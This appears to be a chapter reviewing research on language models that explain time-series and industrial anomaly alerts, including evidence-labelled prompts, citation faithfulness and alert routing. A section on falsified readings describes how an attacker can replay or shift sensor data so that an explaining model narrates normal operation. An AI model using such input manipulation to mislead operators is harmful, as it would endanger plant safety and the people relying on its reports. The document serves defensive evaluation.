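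Even the accuracy score does not measure agreement with the signal, because the judge received the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, but no readings. The judge was also instructed to ignore errors in position. One AXIS answer with a perfect score of 5.00 mentions an increase "at steps 6 and 7 (2.27, 1.73, 2.38)", which assigns three values to two steps. AXIS also had the advantage of training on answers from the same process that produced the reference answers, and the paper reports no such training for the competing systems.

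Removing the context hint lowered the true-or-false score from 3.65 to 2.44, the largest drop in the table. This supports the claim that a model needs context to decide whether a window is abnormal. On open-ended questions, however, removing the context hint lowered the score by only 0.27 points, while removing the task hint lowered it by 0.69. The task hint is identical for every series, so it contains no information about any particular one, yet the accuracy score fell from 2.87 to 2.13 without it. The judge may have been rewarding answers written in the expected style, or removing an input the model depended on may have made its text worse in general.

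The human evaluation is better evidence. Two experts assessed the answers to each of 140 questions while looking at a plot of the series, and on average they ranked AXIS first on all three question types. The plot would have let them spot a spike that wasn't in the data, but probably not a slightly wrong number. They also had the reference answer, which may have influenced them. Their rankings show which system's answers they preferred, but not how many statements in the best answer were true.

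Choosing the right answer and explaining it were also partly separate skills. With a language model trained on computer code, AXIS's multiple-choice score rose to 4.40, while its open-ended score fell to 2.72. Lan and colleagues report good detection results on nine public datasets, but the network that reads the series produced them without a language model, so they provide no evidence about the explanations.

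### Training on worked statistical examples

Models often do better with a plot than with a column of numbers, but they tend to describe plots in vague terms such as "a sudden change". In *AnomSeer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to reason more precisely, as a statistician would. They used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025 that accepts images.

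First, a program wrote a worked example, called an expert trace, for each of 3,200 artificial series. It checked each series for extreme values, changes in trend, repeating cycles and unusual segments, then looked up the true type of the anomaly and ran a test suited to that type. For a change of frequency, it measured the cycle length in a sliding window. In one trace, the typical cycle lasts 50.2 time steps with a spread of 4.8, and eight windows fall more than three spreads away, outside the range 35.8 to 64.6. Every trace ends by stating the anomaly's true interval, and human experts polished the wording.

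Code computed these statistics, so they are more trustworthy than numbers a language model might write. But the true label determined both the choice of test and the conclusion.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its better answers more likely. For each series, the model received a plot and wrote five answers, each with its reasoning, an anomaly type and one or more intervals. Each answer received two scores. The task score weighted the intervals at 70%, the type at 20% and the format at 10%. The text score measured how closely the reasoning resembled the expert trace by pairing words across the two texts as closely in meaning as possible.

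The training program standardised each score across the five answers and combined them:

$$A = A_{\text{task}} + 0.3\left(A_{\text{text}} - \frac{A_{\text{text}}\cdot A_{\text{task}}}{\lVert A_{\text{task}}\rVert^2}\,A_{\text{task}}\right)$$

Here $A_{\text{task}}$ and $A_{\text{text}}$ are lists of five standardised scores, one per answer. The bracket removes the part of the text scores that only repeats the task scores. If the two lists are perfectly correlated, the bracket is zero and the text scores add nothing.

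Neither score measures whether a statement is true of the series. The text score would probably differ little between "a z-score of 4.2" and "a z-score of 2.4", because the sentences differ by only one number.

Training greatly improved detection. On artificial series from Zhou and Yu's generator, the 3-billion-parameter model reached an average affinity F1 of 79.3 and the larger model reached 84.4, compared with 58.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41.2 for GPT-4o, both now old models. The next table shows what each part of the training contributed to the smaller model's performance.

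| Training | Frequency | Trend | Out of range | Point | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score only | 50.4 | 77.8 | 81.8 | 80.6 | 72.7 |
| With traces written by GPT-4o | 49.8 | 79.5 | 84.4 | 86.1 | 75.0 |
| With expert traces, overlap between scores kept | 53.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 75.9 |
| With expert traces, overlap removed | 58.9 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 79.3 |

The expert traces helped most with frequency changes, where traces written by GPT-4o did not help at all. Models therefore learn to locate anomalies better from examples built on real statistics than from examples that are only well written.

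Zhang and colleagues did not score the accuracy of the explanations, so it remains unknown. They showed that after training, the model's text was more similar to the expert traces and its vocabulary had changed. Common words included "global", "sudden" and "change" before training, and "timestamp", "intervals" and "amplitude" afterwards, but a false explanation can also contain the later words. The larger model's explanations led to the correct type of anomaly only 65.0% of the time.

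After training, the model has no tools and receives only a plot. The plot shows 1,000 readings in an image 805 pixels wide and 124 high, so each reading has less than one column of pixels. The model could estimate a z-score from such an image but could not calculate one. Four published sample answers contain none of the z-scores, gradients or cycle lengths found throughout the expert traces, so they avoid invented statistics, but the answers can still be inconsistent. One describes three spikes that quickly return to normal, near steps 350, 880 and 900, and then reports two anomalies lasting 100 and 70 steps, from 350 to 450 and from 880 to 950.

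### Looking first, then measuring

Instead of training a model to imitate statistical reasoning, a developer can let it request the statistics. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomaMind*, divide this work among four roles, each filled by a language model:

1. The locator looks at a plot and lists suspicious intervals.
2. The actor investigates them with four numerical tools. One returns summary statistics, one finds readings far from the mean, one finds sudden changes, and one returns the readings between two positions. The actor can choose each call in light of earlier results.
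3. The detector reads the suspicious intervals and the full transcript of calls and results. It then writes the final intervals, with an explanation for each.
4. The evaluator reads short summaries of the evidence and the result. It either accepts the result or sends it back to the actor with advice, at most four times.

The tool for sudden changes computes a z-score for the step from one reading to the next:

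$$z_t = \frac{(x_t - x_{t-1}) - \mu_\Delta}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

Here $\mu_\Delta$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the mean and standard deviation of all such steps. This catches events that an ordinary z-score misses. For example, in a signal that swings between high and low all day, a mid-range value is normal, but a drop to that value within one step may be unusual.

In a published example, the locator marked a valley in a repeating signal. The first check found no unusual values there, but the second found sharp changes, and the individual readings showed a quick recovery. The detector narrowed the anomaly to the single reading at position 1083, and the evaluator accepted the result.

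Gemini 3.1 Flash filled three of the roles without further training. The detector was Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, which Tao and colleagues trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate answers that Gemini had written in the detector's role, including wrong ones, since nobody filtered them by performance. Reinforcement learning followed. For a window with true anomalous points $Y$ and predicted points $P$, a correctly formatted answer earned

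$$R = \frac{2\,|P \cap Y|}{|P| + |Y|}$$

which is the F1 of the predicted points. In a normal window, the reward was 1 for reporting nothing and shrank as the false alarm grew.

This formula does not include the explanation, but the reward still affects it because training makes all the words of an answer more likely or less likely together. Suppose the detector had correctly reported position 1083 but given an exceptionally low value as the reason, when the first tool had shown the opposite. The answer would still earn the full reward of 1, and training could make that false reason more likely. Tao and colleagues state that "explanation faithfulness is not separately evaluated".

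They did measure detection thoroughly, on one dataset of web traffic (YAHOO) and three of service and machine performance. The table gives F1 scores.

| Version | YAHOO | KPI | WSD | IOPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.891 | 0.606 | 0.805 | 0.855 | 0.789 |
| Detector trained by imitation only | 0.782 | 0.475 | 0.742 | 0.801 | 0.700 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B as detector | 0.220 | 0.065 | 0.404 | 0.400 | 0.272 |
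| Untrained Gemini in all four roles | 0.848 | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.761 | 0.701 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B alone, without the other roles or tools | 0.526 | 0.367 | 0.392 | 0.283 | 0.392 |

An untrained Qwen3-8B averaged only 0.272 even with the whole transcript as evidence, less than a trained one given only the readings. Some of this shortfall may come from incorrectly formatted answers. Imitation training brought Qwen3-8B level with Gemini, and reinforcement learning then improved it further.

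Letting the actor choose its measurements also helped. When a fixed routine called the same tools for every window, F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.635 on WSD and from 0.606 to 0.574 on KPI, even though the adaptive version made only about 0.3 more calls per window. This somewhat supports the objection to fixed summaries, because the fixed routine resembles an evidence record that always has the same columns. But the detector had trained on transcripts from an adaptive actor, which put the fixed routine at a disadvantage.

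These scores exclude series without anomalies, so they do not count false alarms on a machine that stays healthy throughout. The system also rescales each series and subtracts its long-term trend before any model receives it, so an explanation based on these data cannot give a temperature in degrees and could miss a slow, steady rise. The z-scores use averages over the whole test series, including readings from after the event, which a live system would not have.

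For explanations, AnomaMind's main advantage is its transcript, which contains every query and its result in readable form. A program could therefore compare each number in an explanation with what the tools returned. The evaluator cannot make this comparison because it receives only one-sentence summaries, and it is also instructed to accept uncertain cases.

As another safeguard, Li and Zhao let the assistant for oil, water and air pipelines answer "uncertain" and list the possible faults when the sensor tables it requests are not enough to identify one.

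### Lists of peaks

*Peak-Detector* trains a model on explanations that GPT-4o wrote after being given the correct heartbeats. Li and colleagues reduce each heart signal to a list of its local high and low points, each with a time and a height. This list is shorter than the raw readings but more detailed than summary statistics. For electrocardiograms, it keeps about 13% of the readings. Joining the listed points with a smooth curve reproduces the signals with a correlation above 0.90. The list preserves the order and much of the shape of the signal, and a reader can look up any peak that an explanation mentions.

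Training again rewarded only the answer, based on its format, the positions and number of the heartbeats, and the resulting heart rate. Unlike the developers of the other systems, Li and colleagues measured whether the explanations agree with the input signal. The trained model scored 98.1 out of 100 on this test.

They also separate two kinds of error in the training explanations: a timestamp, height or interval that contradicts the input, and a medical reason that lacks support even though every number is right. They checked for contradictions on a large scale and found none. A person has to judge the medical reasons, so they examined only a sample of those.

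An explanation can agree with its input and still be wrong. In a published example, GPT-4o gives the interval between two heartbeats as 94 seconds and the heart rate as 64 beats per minute, but a 94-second interval would mean 0.64 beats per minute. The heart rate is right if the 94 "seconds" are 94 readings taken at 100 per second, which makes the interval 0.94 seconds. The error comes from the timestamps in the input, so checking the explanation against those timestamps would not catch it.

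## Prompts that tie each statement to numbered evidence

An engineer who doubts a sentence in a diagnosis needs to know which measurement it came from. An evidence-bound prompt includes instructions for the model to use only the evidence record and to name a numbered item for each statement, so the engineer can check that item instead of the whole record.

### The parts of the prompt

In their survey of 47 time-series agents, Chen and colleagues include a prompt template for explaining anomalies. It has most of the parts that such a prompt needs. They distilled it from the requirements of several systems, so it is not any system's actual prompt and has no test results.

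The template lists the allowed inputs: the readings in the suspicious window, the detector's scores and thresholds, recent history, logs and related alerts, and sometimes past cases. The model should therefore not report a motor current that no sensor measured.

It also tells the model to keep the detector's evidence separate from the context and to check whether the two agree. Context often describes what usually happens, not what happened this time. For example, *AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) gives its model a reference entry on sensor drift that lists ageing and a shifted calibration as possible causes. The entry is the same whether or not this sensor has aged, so it can suggest a hypothesis but cannot confirm one.

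The model may answer "normal", "anomalous" or "uncertain", so it doesn't have to guess when the evidence is weak or conflicting. The instructions also warn it against claiming too much in those cases. It answers in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. A separate field for the suspected cause helps keep guesses out of the description of the readings.

The template has no identifiers, and one free-text field holds the evidence for the whole answer, so a reader can't tell which item supports which sentence. The template also requires the model to compare observed values with expected behaviour, which ordinary code does more reliably, and to give a confidence level, although the inputs provide no basis for one.

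A version for the invented pump can fix these problems. In the record below, labels beginning with E mark evidence from the sensors and the detector, and those beginning with C mark context. The overdue greasing is new to the example.

| Label | Content |
|---|---|
| E1 | Anomaly score 0.82, threshold 0.60 |
| E2 | Bearing temperature: mean rose from 61.0 to 67.0 °C, z = 4.0, large increase |
| E3 | Vibration: mean went from 2.1 to 2.2 mm/s, z = 0.5, stable |
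| E4 | Motor current: no sensor |
| C1 | Maintenance log: greasing three weeks overdue |

The instructions could then be short:

> Explain this alert using only the items above. Under "findings", write one fact per sentence and end each sentence with the label of the E item it comes from. Copy numbers and units exactly. Under "hypotheses", list possible causes, each with the items that make it worth testing and an inspection that could rule it out. If the items do not favour any cause, write "uncertain". Under "missing data", list what you would need to know. Do not change the detector's decision.

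A good answer would list "Mean bearing temperature rose from 61.0 to 67.0 °C (E2)" as a finding and "The bearing may lack grease (E2, C1)" as a hypothesis, with a suggestion to open the housing and look. It would list motor current under missing data.

Software can enforce some of this by rejecting a finding that has no label, or one that cites an E9 that does not exist.

### Violated rules as evidence

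*Detect First, Explain Later* uses the physical rules that a plant has broken as its numbered evidence. Engineers write the rules from plant documents and their knowledge of the process. Water flowing into a tank should match the rise in the tank's level, and opening a valve should increase the flow. Readings should also stay within their operating range and not change too fast.

Each rule $i$ turns the readings $x_t$ at time $t$ into a violation score, $s_i(t) = f_i(x_t)$. The detector takes the worst score at each moment, and then the worst of those over a window of $W = 30$ time steps:

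$$S(t) = \max_i s_i(t), \qquad S_{\text{window}}(t) = \max_{t-W \le \tau \le t} S(\tau)$$

It raises an alarm when $S_{\text{window}}(t) \ge \theta$. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, writes an explanation when $S_{\text{window}}(t) \ge \theta_g$.

A violation that lasts a single time step keeps the window score high for the next 30, so neither the score nor the length of an alarm shows how long a violation lasted. A separate memory tracks how long each rule has stayed broken and how severely, and the record for GPT-5-mini comes from this memory. If the model calls a violation "sustained", support for that word has to come from this memory.

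The explanation does not affect the score. The paper tests this on HAI, a dataset from an industrial testbed with several connected processes, and BATADAL, which represents a water distribution network. An attack counts as detected if any alarm overlaps it.

| Version | HAI, F1 | HAI, attacks found | BATADAL, F1 | BATADAL, attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Memory | 0.310 | 65.5% | 0.170 | 60.0% |
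| Memory and GPT-5-mini | 0.309 | 65.5% | 0.170 | 60.0% |

Adding the language model changed almost nothing, as intended. The total failure without memory is harder to explain. Under the formulas, the window score can cross the threshold only if a momentary score has crossed it, so a detector without memory should catch at least the start of the same events. A later processing step discards events shorter than five to eight time steps, which may have removed all the brief crossings. The window would extend them to about 30 steps, long enough to be kept. The improvement would then come from prolonging short violations and not, as the paper argues, from distinguishing lasting violations from brief ones.

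The next table compares the rule-based detector with two detectors that learn from normal data. One is an isolation forest, which flags readings that are easy to separate from the rest. The other is an autoencoder, the kind of reconstruction detector described earlier.

| Dataset | Detector | Attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAI | Rules and memory | 56.6% | 20 |
| HAI | Isolation forest | 98.0% | 328 |
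| HAI | Autoencoder | 100.0% | 723 |
| BATADAL | Rules and memory | 60.0% | 21 |
| BATADAL | Isolation forest | 100.0% | 127 |
| BATADAL | Autoencoder | 60.0% | 2 |

The paper reports 4 false alarms for its own detector on HAI, but that is an average over five files, while the figures for the other two detectors are totals. Its detector raised 20 false alarms in total, against 328 and 723 for the others, which is still a large difference. On BATADAL, the autoencoder found the same share of attacks with a tenth of the false alarms.

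The HAI results also contradict each other. Precision is 0.236 when the paper pools the files, but ranges from 0.339 to 0.852 in the individual files. Pooled precision can't be lower than that of the worst file, so the two sets of results must come from different runs or settings. The share of attacks detected also differs, at 65.5% when the paper pools the files and 56.6% when it averages them, but this is possible if some files contain more attacks than others.

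On BATADAL, the detector's precision was 0.129, so about seven in eight of the moments it flagged lay outside any attack. An explanation of one of these false alarms could correctly cite rules that the readings broke, even though no attack was under way.

Many BATADAL alarms would get no explanation. The paper requires the explanation threshold $\theta_g$ to be no higher than the alarm threshold $\theta$, which would make every alarm eligible for an explanation. Both thresholds are 0.60 on HAI. On BATADAL, the alarm threshold is 0.25 but the explanation threshold is still 0.60, so an alarm that never scores above 0.60 goes unexplained. These settings conflict with the stated design, although there can be good reasons to explain only some alerts.

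### The published diagnosis

The paper prints one explanation, which GPT-5-mini generated during an attack in the HAI data. The explanation cites Constraint_04 for a "sustained inconsistency observed between flow measurements and tank level dynamics" and Constraint_07 for an actuator, such as a valve or pump, that did not match its expected state. It concludes that the violations "suggest a potential integrity attack affecting process control".

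The conclusion has no label, and neither of the cited rules can distinguish an attack from a fault. For example, a valve that sticks while the control system reports it open could break both. The output format includes a field for the stage of the attack, which may also have encouraged the diagnosis. The explanation does not identify the tank or give the size of the mismatch.

The paper evaluates its explanations only qualitatively. It describes them as generally consistent with the rules they cite, and as more cautious when the evidence was weak, but it does not count how many were right. According to the paper, no dataset labels the stages of an attack, so the explanations' claims about those stages could not be scored. Whether a cited rule supports its sentence could have been checked without such labels, but the paper leaves an automatic check to future work.

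An explanation can also be accurate and correctly cited but omit something important. When several rules were broken at once, the prompt instructed GPT-5-mini to explain the most persistent and severe violations and not to resolve conflicts between them. The explanation could therefore omit a milder violation even if it pointed to a broken flow meter.

Other designs let the language model make some of the decisions. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) describes an earlier system by the same team, which used the model to identify attacks when fixed rules reached no verdict. A filter then rejected any diagnosis that was physically impossible given the state of the valves and pumps. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5-mini to explain clear verdicts without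 changing them and to decide ambiguous cases. In the ambiguous cases, the explanation justifies the model's own verdict, and there is no separate detector decision to compare it with.

Some of the evidence in the system by Woo and colleagues is written by a language model. One call to GPT-5-mini turns statistics from normal operation into sentences about how a sensor should behave, and a second call uses those sentences to explain the anomaly. If the first call describes the statistics badly, the explanation can cite a sentence accurately and still be wrong. Each sentence would therefore need its own label linking it to the statistics it describes. In the one published example, the explanation of an abnormal tank level listed a valve and a pump as possible causes, and according to the attack log, the attacker had forced that valve open.

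### Exact quotations from network traffic

An alternative to labels is to make the model quote its input. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*. They used Modbus messages rather than sensor readings. Modbus is a protocol that industrial controllers use to exchange measurements and commands. They reduced each message to six short codes for its direction, command, device, length, time since the previous message and any error.

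GPT-4o first labelled each message "normal" or "critical", and was right about 98% of the time on both datasets. In a second call, it received the message and the label and had to justify the label by copying codes from the message. Every quotation was exact. Kong and colleagues call this test a "syntactic grounding check" because it shows only that the quoted text occurs in the input. Copying from a list of six codes is also much easier than finding the right number in a long table.

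They then tested whether the quoted codes mattered to the label by changing the message and asking GPT-4o to classify it again.

| Change to the message | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the quoted codes (sufficiency) | Same label, with no loss of stated confidence, in 95.64% of cases |
| Remove the quoted codes (necessity) | Different label in 73.15% of cases |
| Make the one edit that GPT-4o said would change the label | Different label in 23.43% of cases |

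In the necessity test, removing the quoted codes changed 95.27% of the critical labels but only 44.19% of the normal ones. This makes sense if one or two suspicious codes are enough for a critical label, while a normal label requires that nothing in the message be suspicious. Explanations of sensor data have the same difficulty, because one item can support "bearing temperature rose", but supporting "nothing else was abnormal" requires the entire record.

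The necessity test may overstate how much the quoted codes mattered. Removing up to three of six codes leaves an odd, incomplete message, which might change the label whichever codes are missing. Removing the same number of unquoted codes would show how large this effect is, but the study does not report such a comparison. GPT-4o could usually point to codes that mattered, but its low score for proposed edits shows that it was poor at predicting how changes would affect its own decision.

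Both tests concern the reasons for GPT-4o's label, so they measure how faithful the explanation is to the detector. They would give the same results if the label were wrong. In the pump system, the detector is a separate program, so removing E2 from the prompt would show whether the written explanation depends on E2, but not whether the alert does.

### Errors with the evidence supplied

A model can still make factual errors when its prompt limits it to a short list of evidence. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these errors at OCBC, a Singapore bank that uses a classifier to look for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. The data are transactions, but the detector, record and writer are arranged the same way as for the pump.

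For each suspicious customer, a method called SHAP divides the classifier's score among 280 features, such as the ratio of money received to money sent. The language model gets the ten features that contributed most, each with its value, meaning and contribution to the score. The prompt requires it to cite only these ten, to name the features behind each red flag, and not to speculate.

Three open models from 2025 explained 20 alerts, and evaluators rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

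| Model | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Red flags per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.20 | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.55 | 2.80 | 3.55 |

With the same prompt and evidence, accuracy ratings ranged from 2.55 to 4.20 across models. GPT-OSS-120B made the fewest factual errors, but it also raised the fewest red flags, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake. Its completeness rating was below 3.

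The most common errors were exaggerating a feature's contribution, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of money received to money sent, even though the prompt explained what each feature meant. A sentence can name the right feature and still contain either error. Requiring the model to copy numbers exactly would help with the first error, because software can compare the number with the record. It would not help with the second, because the model may copy the ratio correctly and still misinterpret it.

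One of the published explanations seems to mistake a customer's age for the age of the customer's accounts. It describes the entity as having "been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that somebody may be misusing established accounts. The 32 years are probably the customer's age, because the classifier's most influential feature overall is the number of days since the customer's birth.

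Zhang and colleagues responded to the errors with stricter prompts and regular human review, but they do not report new ratings. All 20 alerts were about confirmed money mules, so the ratings do not show what the models would write about an innocent customer. Machine alerts are often mostly false alarms, so testing how the models explain those would be more important than testing confirmed cases.

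### Real citations that do not support their sentences

A statement can cite a numbered item that exists but does not support it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) measured how often this happens when models cite biomedical papers. Two language models judged 4,649 citations to papers and other records that exist, and found that 15.9% and 10.6%, respectively, did not support the claim. The stricter judge found that only about 37% supported it fully. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the body of a paper. These percentages also do not apply to sensor explanations, because choosing among five items in a pump's record is easier than choosing among millions of papers.

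Citations can fail in the same ways here. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) sorts citations into five levels, from supported to fabricated. Every label in the following pump examples exists in the record.

| Level | Sentence | What the cited item holds |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "Mean bearing temperature rose by 6.0 °C (E2)." | Exactly this change |
| Amplified | "Vibration rose (E3)." | A rise too small to count as a change |
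| Contradicted | "Vibration fell (E3)." | A slight rise |
| Misattributed | "The bearing lacks grease (E2)." | A temperature, which is only indirect evidence |
| Fabricated | "Motor current climbed to 48 A (E1)." | Only the anomaly score and its threshold |

A program that checks only whether the labels exist would accept all five bad sentences. Comparing numbers would catch the one about motor current and possibly no others, because three of the other four contain no numbers. Catching those three requires checking their meaning after the model has written its draft.

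These failures are possible because a model predicts evidence labels the same way it predicts any other text. It is likely to write "(E2)" after a sentence about a hot bearing, whether or not it used E2 to write that sentence. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how a model can answer from what it learned in training and then attach a source that looks suitable, and may even happen to be correct. A model could write "The bearing may lack grease (E2, C1)" based on the maintenance log, or based on the many training texts that link hot bearings to a lack of grease.

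*Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which is about corporate sustainability reports, therefore sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The source must be among those supplied, support the statement, and have influenced it. For the pump, a developer could test the third condition by changing C1 to "greased yesterday" and running the prompt again. If the model still suggests a lack of grease and cites C1, the log entry did not influence the hypothesis.

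### Falsified readings

An explanation can meet all three conditions and still be false if somebody has tampered with the sensors. Suppose an attacker replaces the pump's temperature readings with the previous day's while the bearing heats up to 95 °C. The record would show the same mean in both windows. "The bearing temperature was stable (E2)" would cite an item that exists, supports the sentence and led the model to write it.

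*Detect First, Explain Later* cites a real attack of this kind, Stuxnet, malicious software that altered an industrial process while hiding the effects from its operators. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes a subtler version, aimed at a program that tracks electricity demand. The attacker can change the readings but has no access to the explaining model or its prompt. For ten time steps, the attacker shifts each reading by 600 MW, about 1.5 times the program's usual forecast error of 403 MW. A simple threshold may miss a shift this close to the usual error, and the attacker hopes the explanations will keep describing normal operation.

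Detectors can look for tampering, but during operation they have to infer it from the readings that may have been tampered with. Hasan and colleagues train their classifier to recognise replayed data, among other faults, in a weather station's measurements of temperature, dew point and humidity. Their system predicts each reading from earlier readings and the time of day, so a recording from the same hour of a similar day could match the prediction closely. An attacker who replays all three measurements together also preserves the physical relationship between them.

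Rules that connect separate instruments make tampering harder. If an attacker falsifies a tank's level reading and leaves the flow meter alone, the inflow will no longer match the change in level. But the mismatch does not show which instrument is wrong, and an attacker who controls both can keep their readings consistent.

A prompt can at least require wording that claims no more than the record supports. For example, "The probe reported a mean of 67.0 °C (E2)" remains true even if the probe is faulty or an attacker altered its signal before it was recorded, as long as the reader takes "reported" to mean what the system received. "The bearing reached 67.0 °C" could be false in either case, and checking it requires a second thermometer.

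## Deciding which alerts deserve an explanation

Suppose a heatwave warms the room where the invented pump stands. The detector raises an alert, and the language model reports the 6.0 °C rise in bearing temperature (E2) and suggests checking the grease because the log shows greasing is overdue (C1). Both statements fit the record, but the pump is healthy. The explanation has added a measurement, a possible fault and an inspection to a false alarm that would otherwise have been only a score.

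People tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with reasons. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from short profiles whether someone had a high income or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and three of the four groups also saw its written reasons, in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. People who saw reasons followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate. The effect on reliance was small, and it may differ among engineers, since the participants were members of the public.

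*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on incorrect answers, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this reliance. An explanation that accurately describes the data behind a false alarm has no such inconsistencies. Tying the text more closely to the data could therefore make a false alarm harder to recognise, unless the alerts to be explained are chosen by a separate method.

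### Three signals from the detector

*Should LLMs Explain Every Time-Series Alert?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests a router, a program that runs before a language model writes anything and uses three signals from the detector to choose which alerts to explain. The test data are server readings from SMD, a public dataset.

The table shows one way to calculate each signal for the pump. It assumes that 2 in 10,000 healthy windows score 0.82 or more, and that the detector's score depends on the sum of the squared z-scores.

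| Signal | Meaning | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness of the score | How rarely normal operation produces a score this high | 2 in 10,000 windows |
| Margin above the threshold | How far the score exceeds the alert threshold | 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22 |
| Concentration of evidence | How much of the score comes from a few sensors | 98% from bearing temperature |

The last value comes from the z-scores of 4.0 and 0.5, whose squares are 16 and 0.25.

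Extremeness and margin largely overlap. On a single machine with a fixed threshold, a higher score is both rarer and further above the threshold, so the two signals rank alerts in the same order. The rankings can differ only when thresholds or normal scores vary between machines or over time. The separate explanation threshold in *Detect First, Explain Later* works like a margin requirement by itself.

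The concentration of evidence in a few channels adds different information. If dozens of channels each raise a server's score slightly, the cause may be noise, and there would be nothing specific to name in an explanation. But a broken temperature probe also concentrates the evidence in one channel, while a power failure spreads it across all of them. A router that favours concentrated evidence could send the broken probe's alert to the language model, which might explain it as a hot bearing, and leave the power failure unexplained.

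All three signals come from the detector, so they cannot correct its high-confidence mistakes. In the heatwave, the pump's score is extreme, well above the threshold and almost entirely due to one sensor. An outdoor temperature reading would help more than a stricter cut-off.

### Eleven explanations per thousand alerts

On SMD, only 12.5% of the alerts were right. Conservative routing raised the precision of the selected alerts to 51.2%, at a coverage of 0.011. Coverage usually means the share of alerts that receive an explanation. On that reading, 11 of every 1,000 alerts would be explained, and about 6 of those 11 would be right.

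| | Real anomaly | False alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Not explained | 119 | 870 | 989 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A real anomaly was about seven times as likely as a false alarm to get an explanation, so the signals carried information. But nearly half of the explanations would describe false alarms, and about 95% of the real anomalies would get no explanation.

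When the system explains only its most reliable alerts, a missing explanation is almost no evidence that the machine is healthy. Of the 989 unexplained alerts, 119 (12.0%) are real, compared with 12.5% of all alerts. An operator could still easily assume that an unexplained alert is safe to ignore.

The improvement also proved unstable across servers. When *Should LLMs Explain Every Time-Series Alert?* separated the machines used for validation from those used for testing, precision averaged 0.169 ± 0.126 over five such splits. One split reached 0.365, at a coverage of 0.016. The other four must then have averaged

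$$\frac{5(0.169) - 0.365}{4} = 0.12$$

which is about the precision of the alerts before any routing. The share of real alerts may differ between splits, so the router could still have helped on some of them. But someone who installs it on new servers should not expect half of the explained alerts to be real. These results also concern only the choice of alerts, not the quality of the text.

### Asking the language model to decide

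A developer could instead let the language model decline to explain a doubtful alert. The ICML study tried this with DeepSeek-v4-flash, DeepSeek-v4-pro, Qwen-plus and Qwen-flash. The models readily accepted alerts, and their decisions depended on the wording of the prompt. Using the detector's signals to decide which alerts to send to the models reduced the number of model calls and selected alerts more likely to be valid.

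Asking a model for an explanation may encourage it to find something to explain. Pourghasem (2025), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, gave Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, numbers showing how much each reading had influenced a classifier. In some artificial series, no reading mattered much. The prompt stated the cut-off for an influential reading, but the model sometimes claimed that tiny values exceeded it. On a scale of 1 to 5, its explanations of these series scored 2.6 for faithfulness, compared with 5.0 for series with a real influence. When code applied the cut-off and the model was told that no reading was influential, the score rose to 5.0.

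Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Time Series Anomaly Detectors using Large Language Models*, gave models a more specific task. Their detector compared each stretch of a signal with similar stretches from normal operation and flagged it if the difference was too large. Two Llama models that accept images then received a plot of the flagged stretch in blue and a similar normal one in green. The prompt asked whether the two had the same shape at the beginning, middle and end. A third model received the values as text. Some prompts also described the source of the data, such as a mixture of normal and early heartbeats.

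The 18 signals, which included heartbeats, insect activity and power demand, each contained one anomaly. The detector flagged 168 intervals, of which 39 overlapped an anomaly, for a precision of 23%. The next table shows what remained after each model's review, with the final precision calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Description of the data | False alarms removed | True intervals kept | Anomalies still detected | Precision after review |
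|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B, plots | Yes | 26% | 85% | 17 of 18 | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, plots | No | 58% | 67% | 14 of 18 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, plots | Yes | 48% | 85% | 16 of 18 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, plots | No | 5% | 100% | 18 of 18 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, text | Yes | 5% | 97% | 17 of 18 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, text | No | 0% | 100% | 18 of 18 | 23% |

The 90B model removed the most false alarms when it had no description, but it also rejected every true interval for four of the 18 anomalies. That is 22%, though Yang and colleagues call it almost a fifth. The text-only model accepted every alarm when it had no description, so it removed no false alarms.

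Of the two models that saw plots, the 90B model accepted more false alarms when the description was added, while the 11B model rejected far more of them. A developer who tested the description on only one model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The 11B model with a description was arguably the best reviewer, because it matched the highest precision and kept more of the true intervals, but two out of three alerts it accepted were still false.

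This test was also narrower than you might expect from 168 alerts, because four of the signals produced 115 of the 129 false alarms and nine produced none. Yang and colleagues used the known anomalies to set the detector's threshold so that it would catch every one, whereas an operator would have to set it without knowing where the anomalies are.

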